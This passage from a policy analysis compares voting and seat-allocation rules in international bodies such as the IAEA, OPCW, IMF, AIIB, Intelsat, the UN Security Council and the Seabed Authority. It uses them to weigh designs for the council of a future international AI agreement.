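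Even then, the Convention provides only for a review. Changing the number of seats would presumably require an amendment, which a single negative vote can defeat under the Convention's amendment article. If so, one Western state could block any cut to the group's ten seats. Regional shares in an AI agreement could be just as hard to change, so a region that expects its AI industry to grow should be wary of accepting a small initial share.

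### Aviation, shipping and nuclear tests

Three other councils combine capability and geography in different ways. Two belong to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air transport, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which does so for shipping. The third is the Executive Council of the organisation that the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for.

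| Council | Total seats | Seats that depend on capability or economic interest | Other seats | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | 36 | 11 for states of chief importance in air transport; 12 for the largest contributors of air navigation facilities | 13 to represent all major geographic areas | Amendment of 2016 would raise the total to 40; not in force at the 2025 election |
| IMO | 40 | Category A: 10 for the largest interest in providing shipping services. Category B: 10 for the largest interest in seaborne trade | Category C: 20 for other maritime interests and geographic balance | Amendment of 2021 would raise the total to 52; not in force at the 2025 election |
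| Test-ban treaty (planned) | 51 | At least one-third of the seats in each of six regions | One seat per region by alphabetical rotation, and the rest by rotation or election | Treaty not in force |

Like the IAEA, ICAO and the IMO put capability first, but all their member governments vote on which states get the seats. Their treaties describe the kinds of state that should have seats without saying how to measure importance or interest. These seats are no safer than those at the OPCW. ICAO members voted Russia out of the first category in 2022, and IMO members removed it from category A in 2023.

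The wording of a criterion can also give leading seats to unexpected states, as it has at the IMO. Because foreign owners register so many ships in Panama and Liberia, both countries have sat in category A alongside the United States and China. An AI agreement that measured capability by the computing power on a state's territory could similarly favour countries that host other nations' data centres.

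Governments have been slow to ratify both amendments, as they have been with the IAEA's, even though neither would take a seat away from the leading categories and the IMO's would add two seats each to categories A and B. ICAO's amendment needs 128 ratifications, and the IMO's needs acceptance by two-thirds of its members.

The test-ban treaty comes closest to the OPCW's order, since it divides the seats by region before applying a capability test. At least one-third of each region's seats, rounded up, are filled using this test, which makes at least 20 of the 51. The test is more specific than the OPCW's. Regions must consider nuclear capabilities relevant to the treaty, and may also count monitoring stations, technical expertise and budget contributions, in the order of priority they choose.

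For states outside the leading group, the most useful idea in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty may be the alphabetical seat. In each region, one seat goes to whichever state comes first in English alphabetical order among those that have waited longest, so even a country with no allies eventually gets a turn. The treaty also lists the states in each region and puts Israel in the Middle East and South Asia. Disagreement over Israel's region has helped hold up the IAEA's amendment since 1999. These rules are untested because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Those still missing include the United States, China, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

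### Filling a 15-seat AI council in two ways

To see what the order changes, suppose an AI agreement divides the world into five regions and ranks its members by AI capability. The Western group has the states ranked first, third and fifth, and Asia has those ranked second, fourth and sixth. The highest-ranked state in Eastern Europe is twelfth, in Latin America twentieth and in Africa twenty-fifth.

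On the IAEA model, the outgoing council would designate the five most capable states in the world, three Western and two Asian. It would then add the most capable state from each of the three regions left out, for a total of eight reserved seats. The plenary would elect seven more members, two each from Africa and Asia and one from each of the other regions.

Following the OPCW, the treaty would give four seats each to Asia and the Western group, three to Africa, and two each to Eastern Europe and Latin America. It would reserve two of the seats in each of the larger groups, and one in each of the others, for the states with the greatest capability. Regional groups would nominate all 15 members, and the plenary would elect them.

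| Region | IAEA's order: reserved + other seats | OPCW's order: reserved + other seats |
|---|---|---|
| Western group | 3 + 1 | 2 + 2 |
| Asia | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| Latin America | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 |
| Africa | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 |
| Total | 8 + 7 | 7 + 8 |

Each region gets the same number of seats under either order, but the fifth-ranked state does worse under the OPCW's. It is third in its region, so it has to compete for an ordinary seat. Western states with little AI capability benefit because they can compete for two seats instead of one. Under both orders, the best-placed states in Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe have a reserved seat, but the far more capable sixth-ranked state does not.

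The two methods diverge further if the sixth-ranked state overtakes the fifth. Under the IAEA's order, Asia would gain a reserved seat and have five members on the council, and the Western group would drop to three. Under the OPCW's order, nothing would change, because the rising state would still be third in Asia. It would need an ordinary seat or a treaty amendment to join the council. Other states might welcome this stability, but a rising AI power could reasonably ask why it should accept limits from a council that gives its capability no weight.

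For the two most capable states, the larger difference is how easily political opponents could remove them. If the second-ranked state became as unpopular as Russia is now, its opponents would have to claim that five other states were more capable to remove it under the IAEA's order. Under the OPCW's order, they would only need to contest its nomination and win the plenary vote.

China would probably get a seat under either method today, since the OPCW's Asian group nominated it without difficulty in 2024, along with India, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. But the group had five seats to fill that year, while Asia has only four in total in this example. With fewer seats, China would be asking some of its main regional rivals to give up a place.

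## Votes of unequal weight: the IMF, the AIIB and Intelsat

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, uses weighted voting, unlike the IAEA and the OPCW. Members that commit more money get more votes. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China launched, and Intelsat, a satellite organisation that the United States helped set up in 1964, applied the same idea. How much power this gives a leading state depends on what the organisation measures, how it turns the result into votes, and what share of the votes a decision needs.

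### From economic size to votes

An IMF member's quota is the most that it has to provide to the Fund. The quota also largely determines how many votes the member has and how much it can borrow. As a guide to setting quotas, the IMF uses a formula with four inputs, each expressed as the member's share of the world total:

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

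GDP is weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at rates that adjust for price differences. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, a rough sign of how likely it is to need a loan. Reserves are mainly official holdings of foreign currency and gold. The exponent narrows the differences slightly, so a country whose inputs are 100 times as large as another's gets about 79 times the share. The IMF then scales the results to add up to 100%.

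Governments negotiate the actual quotas instead of simply applying the formula, and they cannot change a member's quota without its consent, so old shares tend to survive. Japan has 6.47% of quotas and China 6.40%, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), although China's economy is more than three times as large as Japan's.

Members get one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account) of their quota. They also get an equal number of basic votes, which protect small members. Each country used to have 250 basic votes, but their share of the total shrank as quotas grew (vLex, *What are quotas?*). A reform agreed in 2008 fixed basic votes at 5.502% of all votes (IMF 2010).

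Basic votes raise Ethiopia's share from 0.06% of quotas to 0.09% of votes. Its quota of SDR 300.7 million is worth 3,007 votes, but *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026) puts its total at 4,459, so the other 1,452 must be basic votes. The Marshall Islands has 0.001% of quotas but about 0.03% of votes. The United States drops from 17.4% of quotas to 16.5% of votes, and China has about 6.1% of votes. Basic votes help the smallest members considerably in relative terms, but across all 191 members they make up only 5.5% of the total, so they hardly change who wins.

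The IMF also differs from the IAEA and the OPCW in that every member is represented on its council, the Executive Board. The largest members each have their own director, and the rest form groups, each sharing one director. A director casts all the group's votes together, so a member that disagrees with its group can't vote separately. The groups need not follow regions. In 2017 Israel, which belongs to no regional group at the IAEA, shared a director with countries including Belgium, Armenia and Croatia, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017).

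### How 16.5% becomes a veto

Most IMF decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States, with 16.5% of all votes, needs many allies to win them. But changing quotas or amending the Fund's charter requires 85% of all votes, so the United States can block these changes even if every other member supports them. It is the only member with more than 15% of the votes, and so the only one that can do this alone.

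Other states can block these decisions only by voting together. The 27 members of the European Union can do so because they hold about a quarter of the votes. Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa together hold about 14%, slightly less than they would need.

A state's power to block decisions depends as much on the voting threshold as on its share of the votes. Amendments to the IMF's charter once needed 80% of the votes. In the 1970s, when the American share was heading below 20%, members raised the requirement to 85%, so the United States kept its veto with a smaller share. If negotiators of an AI agreement give a leading state a smaller voting share, they should check whether a higher threshold preserves its veto.

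### Five years waiting for Congress

In December 2010 the IMF's Board of Governors, its plenary body, approved a reform that would double total quotas from about SDR 238.5 billion to SDR 477 billion. The reform would also shift votes towards faster-growing economies, raise China's share from under 4% to about 6%, and put Brazil, China, India and Russia among the IMF's ten largest members. Governments aimed to have it in force by October 2012.

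President Barack Obama's administration had negotiated the package and supported it, but Congress had to approve American participation. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) told members of Congress that the American voting share would fall slightly, the veto would remain, and the country's total financial commitments would not increase. The United States would only have to move money from a supplementary lending arrangement into its quota. Congress still did not approve the reform until December 2015, and it took effect on 26 January 2016.

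The 85% rule therefore gave a veto to a national legislature as well as to a government. An AI agreement could have the same problem if changing its member lists or voting shares requires a treaty amendment, since a president who wants the change may be unable to get the legislature to approve it.

The same thing is happening again with the 50% increase in every quota that members approved at the end of 2023. A uniform increase leaves voting shares unchanged, as Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas* pointed out, although many countries had demanded a redistribution. The increase needs the consent of members with 85% of quotas. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had consented. The United States had not, and its 17.4% would have carried the total past the threshold. Without it, the other members can reach at most 82.6%.

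The IMF's Executive Board can extend the deadline by an ordinary majority, so the United States can't block the quota increase just by letting the deadline pass. In May 2026, the Board moved the deadline to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026). In October, Bessent said the administration was still working to secure congressional approval (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026).

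Any redistribution of shares is further off. In 2024 the IMF's ministerial committee promised possible approaches by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group critical of the Fund, noted that the committee later postponed this to spring 2026 and promised only "a set of principles". The principles ministers endorsed in April 2026 call for shares that better reflect the world economy, while protecting the poorest members and "avoiding excessive change" for any member in a single review (IMF, 2026). Members have also agreed to develop a new formula but have not agreed what it should contain.

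China wants to go faster. In October 2026 the governor of its central bank, Pan Gongsheng, asked for quick agreement on the formula and a clear timetable, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*. Bessent also supports a new formula, but the two governments are unlikely to want the same one. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expected the next review to conclude in 2028 and described the United States and Japan as reluctant to increase China's role substantially. A 2028 conclusion would come 18 years after the last agreed shift in voting shares, and leadership in AI could change several times in a period that long.

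### China's own bank

President Xi proposed the AIIB in October 2013, a year after the IMF reform was due to take effect. The bank lends for roads, power grids and other infrastructure, mostly in Asia, and opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members. China cannot make decisions alone there, but it has a veto, which it lacks at the IMF.

The AIIB calculates votes in much the same way as the IMF. Members receive votes for the capital they subscribe, which depends mainly on the size of their economies, measured by the IMF's 60–40 blend of GDP. Asian and Pacific members hold at least 75% of the capital. The bank shares 12% of all votes equally among its members, more than twice the IMF's proportion, and gives each founder 600 extra votes. China has about 30% of the capital and just over 26% of the votes.

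The AIIB's most important decisions, such as changing its charter, increasing its capital or choosing its president, need the support of two-thirds of the members, holding three-quarters of the votes. Any member with more than 25% of the votes can therefore block them, as China can. Chinese officials said in 2015 that they had not sought a veto, that it resulted from the formula for allocating votes, and that China's share would fall as more countries joined. Membership has since grown to about 110, but China still has just over a quarter of the votes. The United States and Japan have never joined. If either wanted to, China might have to choose between keeping its veto and letting the bank grow.

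China would probably have wanted a bank like the AIIB even if Congress had acted promptly on the IMF, because it had large foreign reserves to invest and construction companies looking for work abroad. The AIIB also does a different job from the IMF. It competes more directly with the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, in which the United States and Japan are dominant shareholders. A closer substitute for the IMF is the emergency fund that China agreed with Brazil, India, Russia and South Africa in 2014. Still, the delay at the IMF may have contributed to the AIIB's founding. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, thought in 2015 that Congress had helped to bring it about. The dates fit, and China had good reason to doubt that existing institutions would make room for it.

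The delay was probably one cause among several, and it may have made other governments readier to join. Britain, Germany and France all became founding members of the AIIB despite American objections. Competing banks can both lend, and borrowers may even benefit, but two competing AI inspectorates would be much worse because states could choose the less demanding one.

### Intelsat's limits on the American vote

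Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide system of communications satellites, is the closest historical case of a technological leader founding an organisation with rules to dilute its own control. In 1964 the United States was well ahead in communications satellites and wanted one global system quickly. But it needed other countries' telephone authorities to invest in the system and connect to it, since a telephone link needs a ground station at each end.

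Under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, each participant's share of the investment also set its share of the votes. Negotiators based these shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic. The United States participated through Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, which had 61%. Western European countries together had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%.

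Comsat held 61% of the votes for the United States, so it could have decided everything under a simple majority rule. For a list of important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and major contracts, the agreement therefore required the votes in favour to exceed the largest participant's share by at least 12.5 percentage points, for a total of 73.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia together held too few votes to make up the difference, so the United States needed some European support. If the governing committee was still deadlocked after 60 days, the margin for certain decisions dropped to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of those three countries.

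Under this rule, the United States could no longer decide these questions alone, but it could still block any proposal, since none could reach 73.5% without Comsat. The agreement also kept Comsat's share from falling below 50.6%, because countries that joined later could take at most 17% in total, with every existing share shrinking in proportion. Comsat also managed the system from day to day, and American companies won most of the early contracts.

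European governments had accepted these terms only for an interim period, and the agreement committed everyone to negotiate again. The definitive agreement, which took effect in 1973, based investment shares on each participant's actual use of the satellites. No board member could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much it used them, and the other members divided any votes above that limit equally.

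An important decision passed if it had the support of either at least four board members who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three board members, however many votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route alone, but it no longer had a veto because it needed three other members to help it block the second.

| Organisation | Leader's share of votes | Requirement for major decisions | Can the leader decide alone? | Can the leader block alone? |
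|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | United States, 16.5% | 85% of votes | No | Yes |
| AIIB | China, about 26% | 75% of votes and two-thirds of members | No | Yes |
| Intelsat, 1964 | United States, 61% | 12.5 points more than the largest participant has | No | Yes |
| Intelsat, 1973 | United States, at most 40% | Two-thirds of votes from at least four board members, or all but three members | No | No |

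An international staff gradually took over management from Comsat during the 1970s. Intelsat avoided the IMF's problem by updating shares automatically according to use. As telephone traffic grew elsewhere, the American share fell to around a quarter in the 1980s without renegotiation.

The United States had reasons beyond generosity to accept this. The Europeans had negotiated as a bloc, and the United States gained a global network and customers for its satellite industry. The stakes were also lower than they would be with AI. A government that lost a vote at Intelsat might pay more for its telephone calls, but it did not have to admit inspectors or halt a project it thought essential to its security.

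Intelsat also did not bring in the Soviet Union, the other leading space power. The Soviet Union had little international telephone traffic, so the formula would have given it a small share despite its rockets and satellites. It stayed out, and in 1971 it and its allies set up Intersputnik, which gave each member one vote. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that one leader can share control with its partners, but much weaker evidence about what two rivals would accept.

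### What could take the place of money

The obvious bases for weighting votes in an AI organisation are financial contributions, computing power and the size of each country's market. They produce very different results, as the table shows. The contribution figures are the shares of the regular UN budget for 2025–27, and the market figures are approximate shares of world GDP. The figures for computing power are invented, but they reflect the large American lead.

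| What earns votes | United States | China | All others | Who can block alone at 85% | Who can block alone at two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 22% | 20% | 58% | United States, China | Neither |
| Market size | 26% | 17% | 57% | United States, China | Neither |
| Computing power | 60% | 20% | 20% | United States, China | United States |

Basing votes on financial contributions has the advantage that governments already agree on how to assess them. It would also give the United States and China nearly equal votes, which might appeal to both. But while the IMF needs its members' money to make loans, an inspectorate doesn't need much money. The IAEA's regular budget is around half a billion dollars a year, far less than AI companies spend, so a state that offers to pay more isn't providing what the organisation lacks most.

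Computing power is closer to what an agreement would regulate, but basing votes on it would reward states for building more, and governments might rush to expand their data centres before the date of the count. Using the same declared figure to set both votes and obligations would help discourage false declarations, because a state that hid a data centre to escape limits would lose votes, and one that exaggerated its capacity would attract more inspectors.

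Weighting votes by computing power would also make Intelsat's 1964 rule unacceptable to China. With the invented shares in the table, a decision would need 72.5% of the vote, which the United States could reach with 12.5 points from other countries. China could neither pass a proposal without the United States nor block one on its own. An 85% threshold would let China block decisions, but it would also let the remaining countries do so if they voted together.

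Basing votes on market size would reward states for the bargaining power that comes from controlling AI companies' access to customers. It would give the European Union and India more influence than a count of computing power would, and it is the nearest equivalent to Intelsat's measure of use. But inspectors can't use market size to find where dangerous models are being trained, and a small country that hosts important data centres could have almost no votes.

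### Why security bodies seldom weight votes

Bodies such as the IAEA and the OPCW don't weight votes, probably in part because their members risk different things from the IMF's members. At the IMF, governments vote on how to use money they have supplied, and a larger lender can lose more. In an arms agreement, a state risks exposing its secrets or weakening its defences. These risks have no common unit, and a small country may have as much to lose as a large one.

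Rival powers would also struggle to agree on the numbers. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept equal seats or equal vetoes without deciding which of them was stronger. Weighted votes would have forced them to quantify the difference, and either might have rejected an agreement that gave it the smaller share. Weighting votes by weapons would have been worse, because it would have rewarded the stockpiles that the agreements were meant to limit.

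A government found to have cheated would also find it easier to dismiss the verdict if it passed only because the richest members had more votes. Formal weights may be unnecessary, since powerful states can influence other governments through aid, trade and alliances.

The International Energy Agency, which Western oil importers founded in 1974 to protect themselves against supply cuts, is a partial exception. It gives every member three votes and allocates further votes by oil consumption. But its members were sharing a commodity they could measure in barrels, not inspecting one another for hidden weapons. An AI organisation would have similar investments and uses to count if it ran shared data centres, but not if it only inspected other people's.

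## Vetoes and double majorities

Equal vetoes, like those of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would spare rival powers an argument over voting shares. A double majority instead protects leading states as a group. A decision needs enough support among them and enough among the other members, counted separately, so a leading state that objects alone can still be outvoted. Whether the United States and China could accept this in an AI agreement depends on how far each would trust the other leading states.

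### What the great powers obtained in 1945

The UN Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, each Council member has one vote. Procedural decisions need any nine votes, while all other decisions need nine votes and the agreement of all five permanent members. In practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision, so a permanent member can let a decision pass without endorsing it.

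The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States settled this formula at Yalta in February 1945. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) gives several reasons for it. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any council member could block action, so restricting that power to five states meant fewer vetoes. The League had also suffered because the United States never joined, and the great powers would have to supply much of the force needed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. At the San Francisco conference that completed the Charter, the sponsoring governments argued that they could not be expected to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

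Some smaller states replied that the veto violated the equality of sovereign states, and that naming the permanent members would stop the UN from adapting as power shifted. Tom Connally, a US senator in the American delegation, told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy, and the smaller states gave way.

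Elected members of the UN Security Council still have some protection. The five permanent members need votes from at least four of the ten elected members to pass anything, so seven elected members can block a decision by abstaining.

The Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the council votes on settling it peacefully. This rule does not cover sanctions or the use of force, and members have long neglected it. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. An AI agreement that gives leading states a veto would need a stricter version of this rule to prevent a state that inspectors caught cheating from vetoing the finding.

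### Who has used the veto

| Permanent member | Vetoes, 1946 to October 2026 | Of these, since 1990 | Of the total, on applications to join the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and the Soviet Union | 158 | 44 | 51 |
| United States | 94 | 27 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 20 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 323 | 91 | 60 |

The figures up to 7 April 2026 come from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), and the table adds the three vetoes that Russia and China have cast since. The table leaves out two vetoes on candidates for secretary-general, because the official records of those private meetings do not show who cast them. Counting vetoes somewhat exaggerates the Soviet record. Sievers and Daws point out in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* that some countries applied for membership repeatedly and the Soviet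 Union vetoed them each time.

The states that used the veto most were usually those that expected to be outvoted. Until 1965 the Soviet Union vetoed often and the United States never did, because most UN members then leaned towards the West. Decolonisation changed the membership, and the United States cast its first veto in 1970. Since then it has used the veto more than any other permanent member, most often to protect Israel. Russia has vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria since 2011. Both countries have used the veto to protect allies at least as much as themselves, so a Chinese or American veto in an AI agreement could shield data centres in many other countries.

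Deadlock in the council has depended heavily on relations between the great powers. In the 1990s, when the permanent members got on relatively well, they vetoed only ten drafts, fewer than in any other decade. Under the same voting rule, they vetoed seven in 2024 alone. These counts exclude proposals that governments dropped because they expected a veto, which Security Council Report considers an important part of the veto's effect.

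### When doing nothing is also a decision

A veto does the most damage to arrangements that have to be renewed. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the panel of experts that monitors UN sanctions on Iran. The draft had 11 votes in favour, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Britain compared this with Russia's veto in March 2024, which ended 14 years of expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. Even before the vote on Iran, Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates the UN secretariat proposed for the panel in April, and the council had not agreed on who should chair the committee on Iran.

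Six weeks later, a veto helped to end a peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. Russia blocked an American draft that would have closed the mission in April 2027, and a Russian draft to extend it for a year then won only three votes. The mandate expired the next day, sooner than under either proposal, as Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. An AI inspectorate whose mandate needed yearly approval would be just as vulnerable to lapsing, even if no government had openly proposed abolishing it.

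Negotiators can reverse the default so that inaction favours enforcement, as they did in 2015 when the council suspended its sanctions on Iran as part of the nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could only help to restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and they and the United States regard the sanctions as back in force. Russia and China dispute that the move was valid, and they vetoed the panel that would have reported on who was breaking the sanctions. The reversed default got around the veto in law, but it could not make Russia and China cooperate with the restored sanctions.

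The veto also applies to the choice of UN secretary-general. In an informal poll in November 2026, the frontrunner, Rebeca Grynspan, drew objections from two permanent members, and Lana Nusseibeh drew one, according to The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026). Neither can be chosen while a permanent member still objects. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, can choose a director-general by a two-thirds majority even if a great power objects. For an AI agreement, the choice between these rules could matter as much as a veto over formal findings, because the director-general would direct the inspectors.

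Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to debate any veto within ten working days. The vetoing state is expected to explain itself, but the debate cannot overturn the veto, as The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* noted. By September 2025, permanent members had vetoed another 17 draft resolutions and three amendments with this rule in place, so the prospect of embarrassment seems to restrain them only weakly.

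Removing a veto later is nearly impossible, because all the permanent members must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter. In November 2026, the senior Russian diplomat Kirill Logvinov said Russia would never agree to limit the veto, according to *Москва* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Србија. Existing vetoes also make other states want their own. Kumari's *सारे सदस्यों को मिले वीटो पावर* reports that India seeks a permanent seat and rejects "second-class" permanent membership without a veto for as long as the veto exists. A country that caught up with the United States and China in AI would probably make the same demand.

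### The Baruch Plan

The first serious attempt to control a dangerous technology through an international body also tried to limit the veto. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that could lead to weapons, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. Most of this came from a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The veto would still apply to all other Council matters.

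The Soviet Union refused, and its concern about votes was reasonable. When the 12-member commission voted on the American approach at the end of 1946, ten members were in favour and none against, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without a veto, the Soviet government would have faced similar majorities on whether it had broken the rules and how to punish it. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, insisted on keeping the great-power unanimity on which the Charter rested.

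The order of events was another obstacle. The United States would have given up its bombs only after controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme and open its territory well before then. Gromyko proposed the reverse, a treaty that banned atomic weapons and required states to destroy them within three months, with controls to be worked out separately. Foreign ownership of mines and plants was also hard to reconcile with the Soviet Union's closed, state-run economy. Stalin already had a bomb programme, which carried out its first test in 1949.

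Baruch therefore probably could not have won Soviet agreement by leaving the veto alone. But his demand made a difficult proposal harder to accept, and it may have gained little. Acheson thought that punishing a great power would mean war, whatever the voting rule. And if the Soviet Union had cheated and attacked, a veto could not have stopped other states from defending themselves.

The two sides were closer to agreement on inspections than on punishment. By December 1946 Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, had accepted that the veto would not apply to the daily work of inspectors, but he kept it for the Security Council's response to violations. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution endorsing the commission's plan.

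Governments later built the IAEA roughly along Molotov's line. Its Board can find a state in violation by majority vote, but the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto, decides on sanctions. In September 2026 Russia and China lost the IAEA vote on reporting Iran, and that same month they vetoed the expert panel in the Security Council. The arrangement leaves punishment uncertain, but it allowed a finding to become public over their objections. For AI, a veto limited to punishment is probably the narrowest one either leading state would accept.

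### Blocking by group at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, lets groups of states block decisions. Its member states elect a council of 36, and half of the seats are for states with particular economic interests or special circumstances.

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Large consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed |
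| B | 4 | The largest investors in seabed mining |
| C | 4 | Major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land |
| D | 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as landlocked and island states |
| E | 18 | States elected to balance the regions and the council as a whole |

Groups A, B and C each form a *chamber*, a set of members whose votes the council counts separately. The developing states in groups D and E together form a fourth. If the council cannot reach consensus, a decision on substance generally needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three members of a four-seat chamber can therefore block a decision that the other 33 council members support, but a single member cannot.

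The same chambers can also make a decision hard to stop. When the Authority's technical commission recommends approving a mining plan, the council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. If the council does not act within the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan is approved. One chamber can therefore prevent a rejection that the rest of the council supports. In an AI agreement, the same method could let a technical body's request for an inspection stand unless both the leading states and the other members voted against it.

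Governments wrote these rules in 1994, largely to satisfy the United States. President Ronald Reagan had rejected the original Law of the Sea Convention in 1982, partly because it gave the United States too little influence over decisions on seabed mining. The revised terms reserve a seat in group A for the state that had the world's largest economy when the Convention entered into force, in November 1994. The seat therefore stays with the United States even if China's economy becomes larger.

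The concession failed to bring in the United States, which took part in the Authority provisionally until November 1998 but has never been able to take the seat as a full party because the Senate has not approved the Convention. Another state fills the seat in the meantime. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law, without the Authority's approval. A reserved seat and a share in a blocking group may be necessary to bring in a leading state, but here they did not overcome domestic opposition to the treaty.

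### Rich and poor states, counted separately

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed both the industrial countries that made most of them and the developing countries whose use was growing. Its Multilateral Fund, financed by developed countries, pays for developing countries to switch to substitutes. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the fund's executive committee. If they cannot agree by consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of those voting and a majority in each group. Four members from either group can therefore block a decision, so neither group can impose conditions or spend the fund's money without support from the other.

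Governments also use this rule to tighten the Protocol's limits on chemicals it already covers, and the tighter limits bind every party, including those that voted against them. The 1987 text required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, representing at least half of all parties' total consumption of the chemicals. In 1990 governments replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developed and developing countries. This is an encouraging precedent for AI, where limits may need updating much faster than states can ratify amendments. The two cases are not closely alike, however, because the leading chemical companies had substitutes to sell and few governments thought the chemicals vital to their security.

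The Global Environment Facility (GEF) finances environmental projects in developing countries. A formal vote on its council requires support from members representing 60% of the participating states and 60% of total contributions. This rule was a compromise reached in 1994 between donors, who wanted votes weighted by contributions, as at the World Bank, and developing countries, which preferred one vote each. No donor has given 40% of the money, so none can block a decision alone, but a few large donors can do so together. Developing countries can block a decision through the 60% requirement for states.

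Both bodies normally decide by consensus, so there is little evidence on how their rules work in a bitter dispute. The rules may still affect the bargaining, since each side knows the other could defeat a proposal.

### A thousand votes for each side of the cocoa trade

UNCTAD's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2026* (2026) is the newest treaty with a double majority. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, hosted the conference that adopted it in February 2026. Exporting countries share 1,000 votes and importing countries another 1,000, however many states are on each side. Each exporter gets five votes, and the rest depend on average exports over the previous three years. Importers' votes depend on their imports, with a minimum of five each. The council recalculates the votes each year, so they follow changes in trade without an amendment to the treaty.

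If members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast on each side, not counting abstentions. Each side has 1,000 votes, so importers cannot outvote exporters by recruiting more members. Within each side, large traders have more influence than small ones.

No single country can hold more than 400 votes, but this cap is too high to prevent one country from vetoing a decision. If a country with 400 votes opposes a decision that every other exporter supports, the decision gets only 60% of the exporters' votes and fails, because it needs two-thirds. The cap would have to be 333 to prevent this. Côte d'Ivoire, which grows about 40% of the world's cocoa, is probably close to having such a veto. The cap does not apply to the European Union, which votes as one member and can almost certainly block decisions among the importers.

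The agreement does make small groups block a proposal twice. If no more than three exporters or three importers cause a proposal to fail, the council votes again within 48 hours, and only a second failure is final. The delay gives other members time to offer a compromise or press the few that object. Adding the same step to an AI agreement would have little downside, perhaps with a longer interval.

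### Two vetoes or two chambers for AI

Giving the United States and China a veto each would be the easiest rule to explain to their legislatures. Neither would have to worry about who else sat on the council or whether its allies stayed loyal. But the council would deadlock over any matter on which the two disagreed, and the Security Council's record suggests that this would include many cases involving their partners. The other members could not override a veto, however large their majority.

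The alternative is to count the votes of leading AI states in one chamber and those of members elected by region in another, and to require a majority in each. But if the first chamber contains only the United States and China, a majority requires both of them, so each can block any decision, as with a veto. Under the Seabed Authority's wording, a chamber blocks a decision only if a majority of its members oppose it. In a chamber of two, both states would have to object, so neither could block a decision alone. Negotiators could easily miss this difference, since both versions sound like a double majority.

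With five members in the leading chamber, three would be enough to pass or block a decision under either wording. That would reduce deadlock, but the choice of the three members besides the United States and China would become critical. If they were Britain, Japan and South Korea, China could lose every contested vote by four to one. It would then be in roughly the Soviet Union's position in 1946, with similar reasons to refuse. The United States would object just as strongly to a chamber in which China had two reliable partners. Even with a balanced choice, the other three could outvote both leaders on a question such as access to the leaders' most advanced laboratories.

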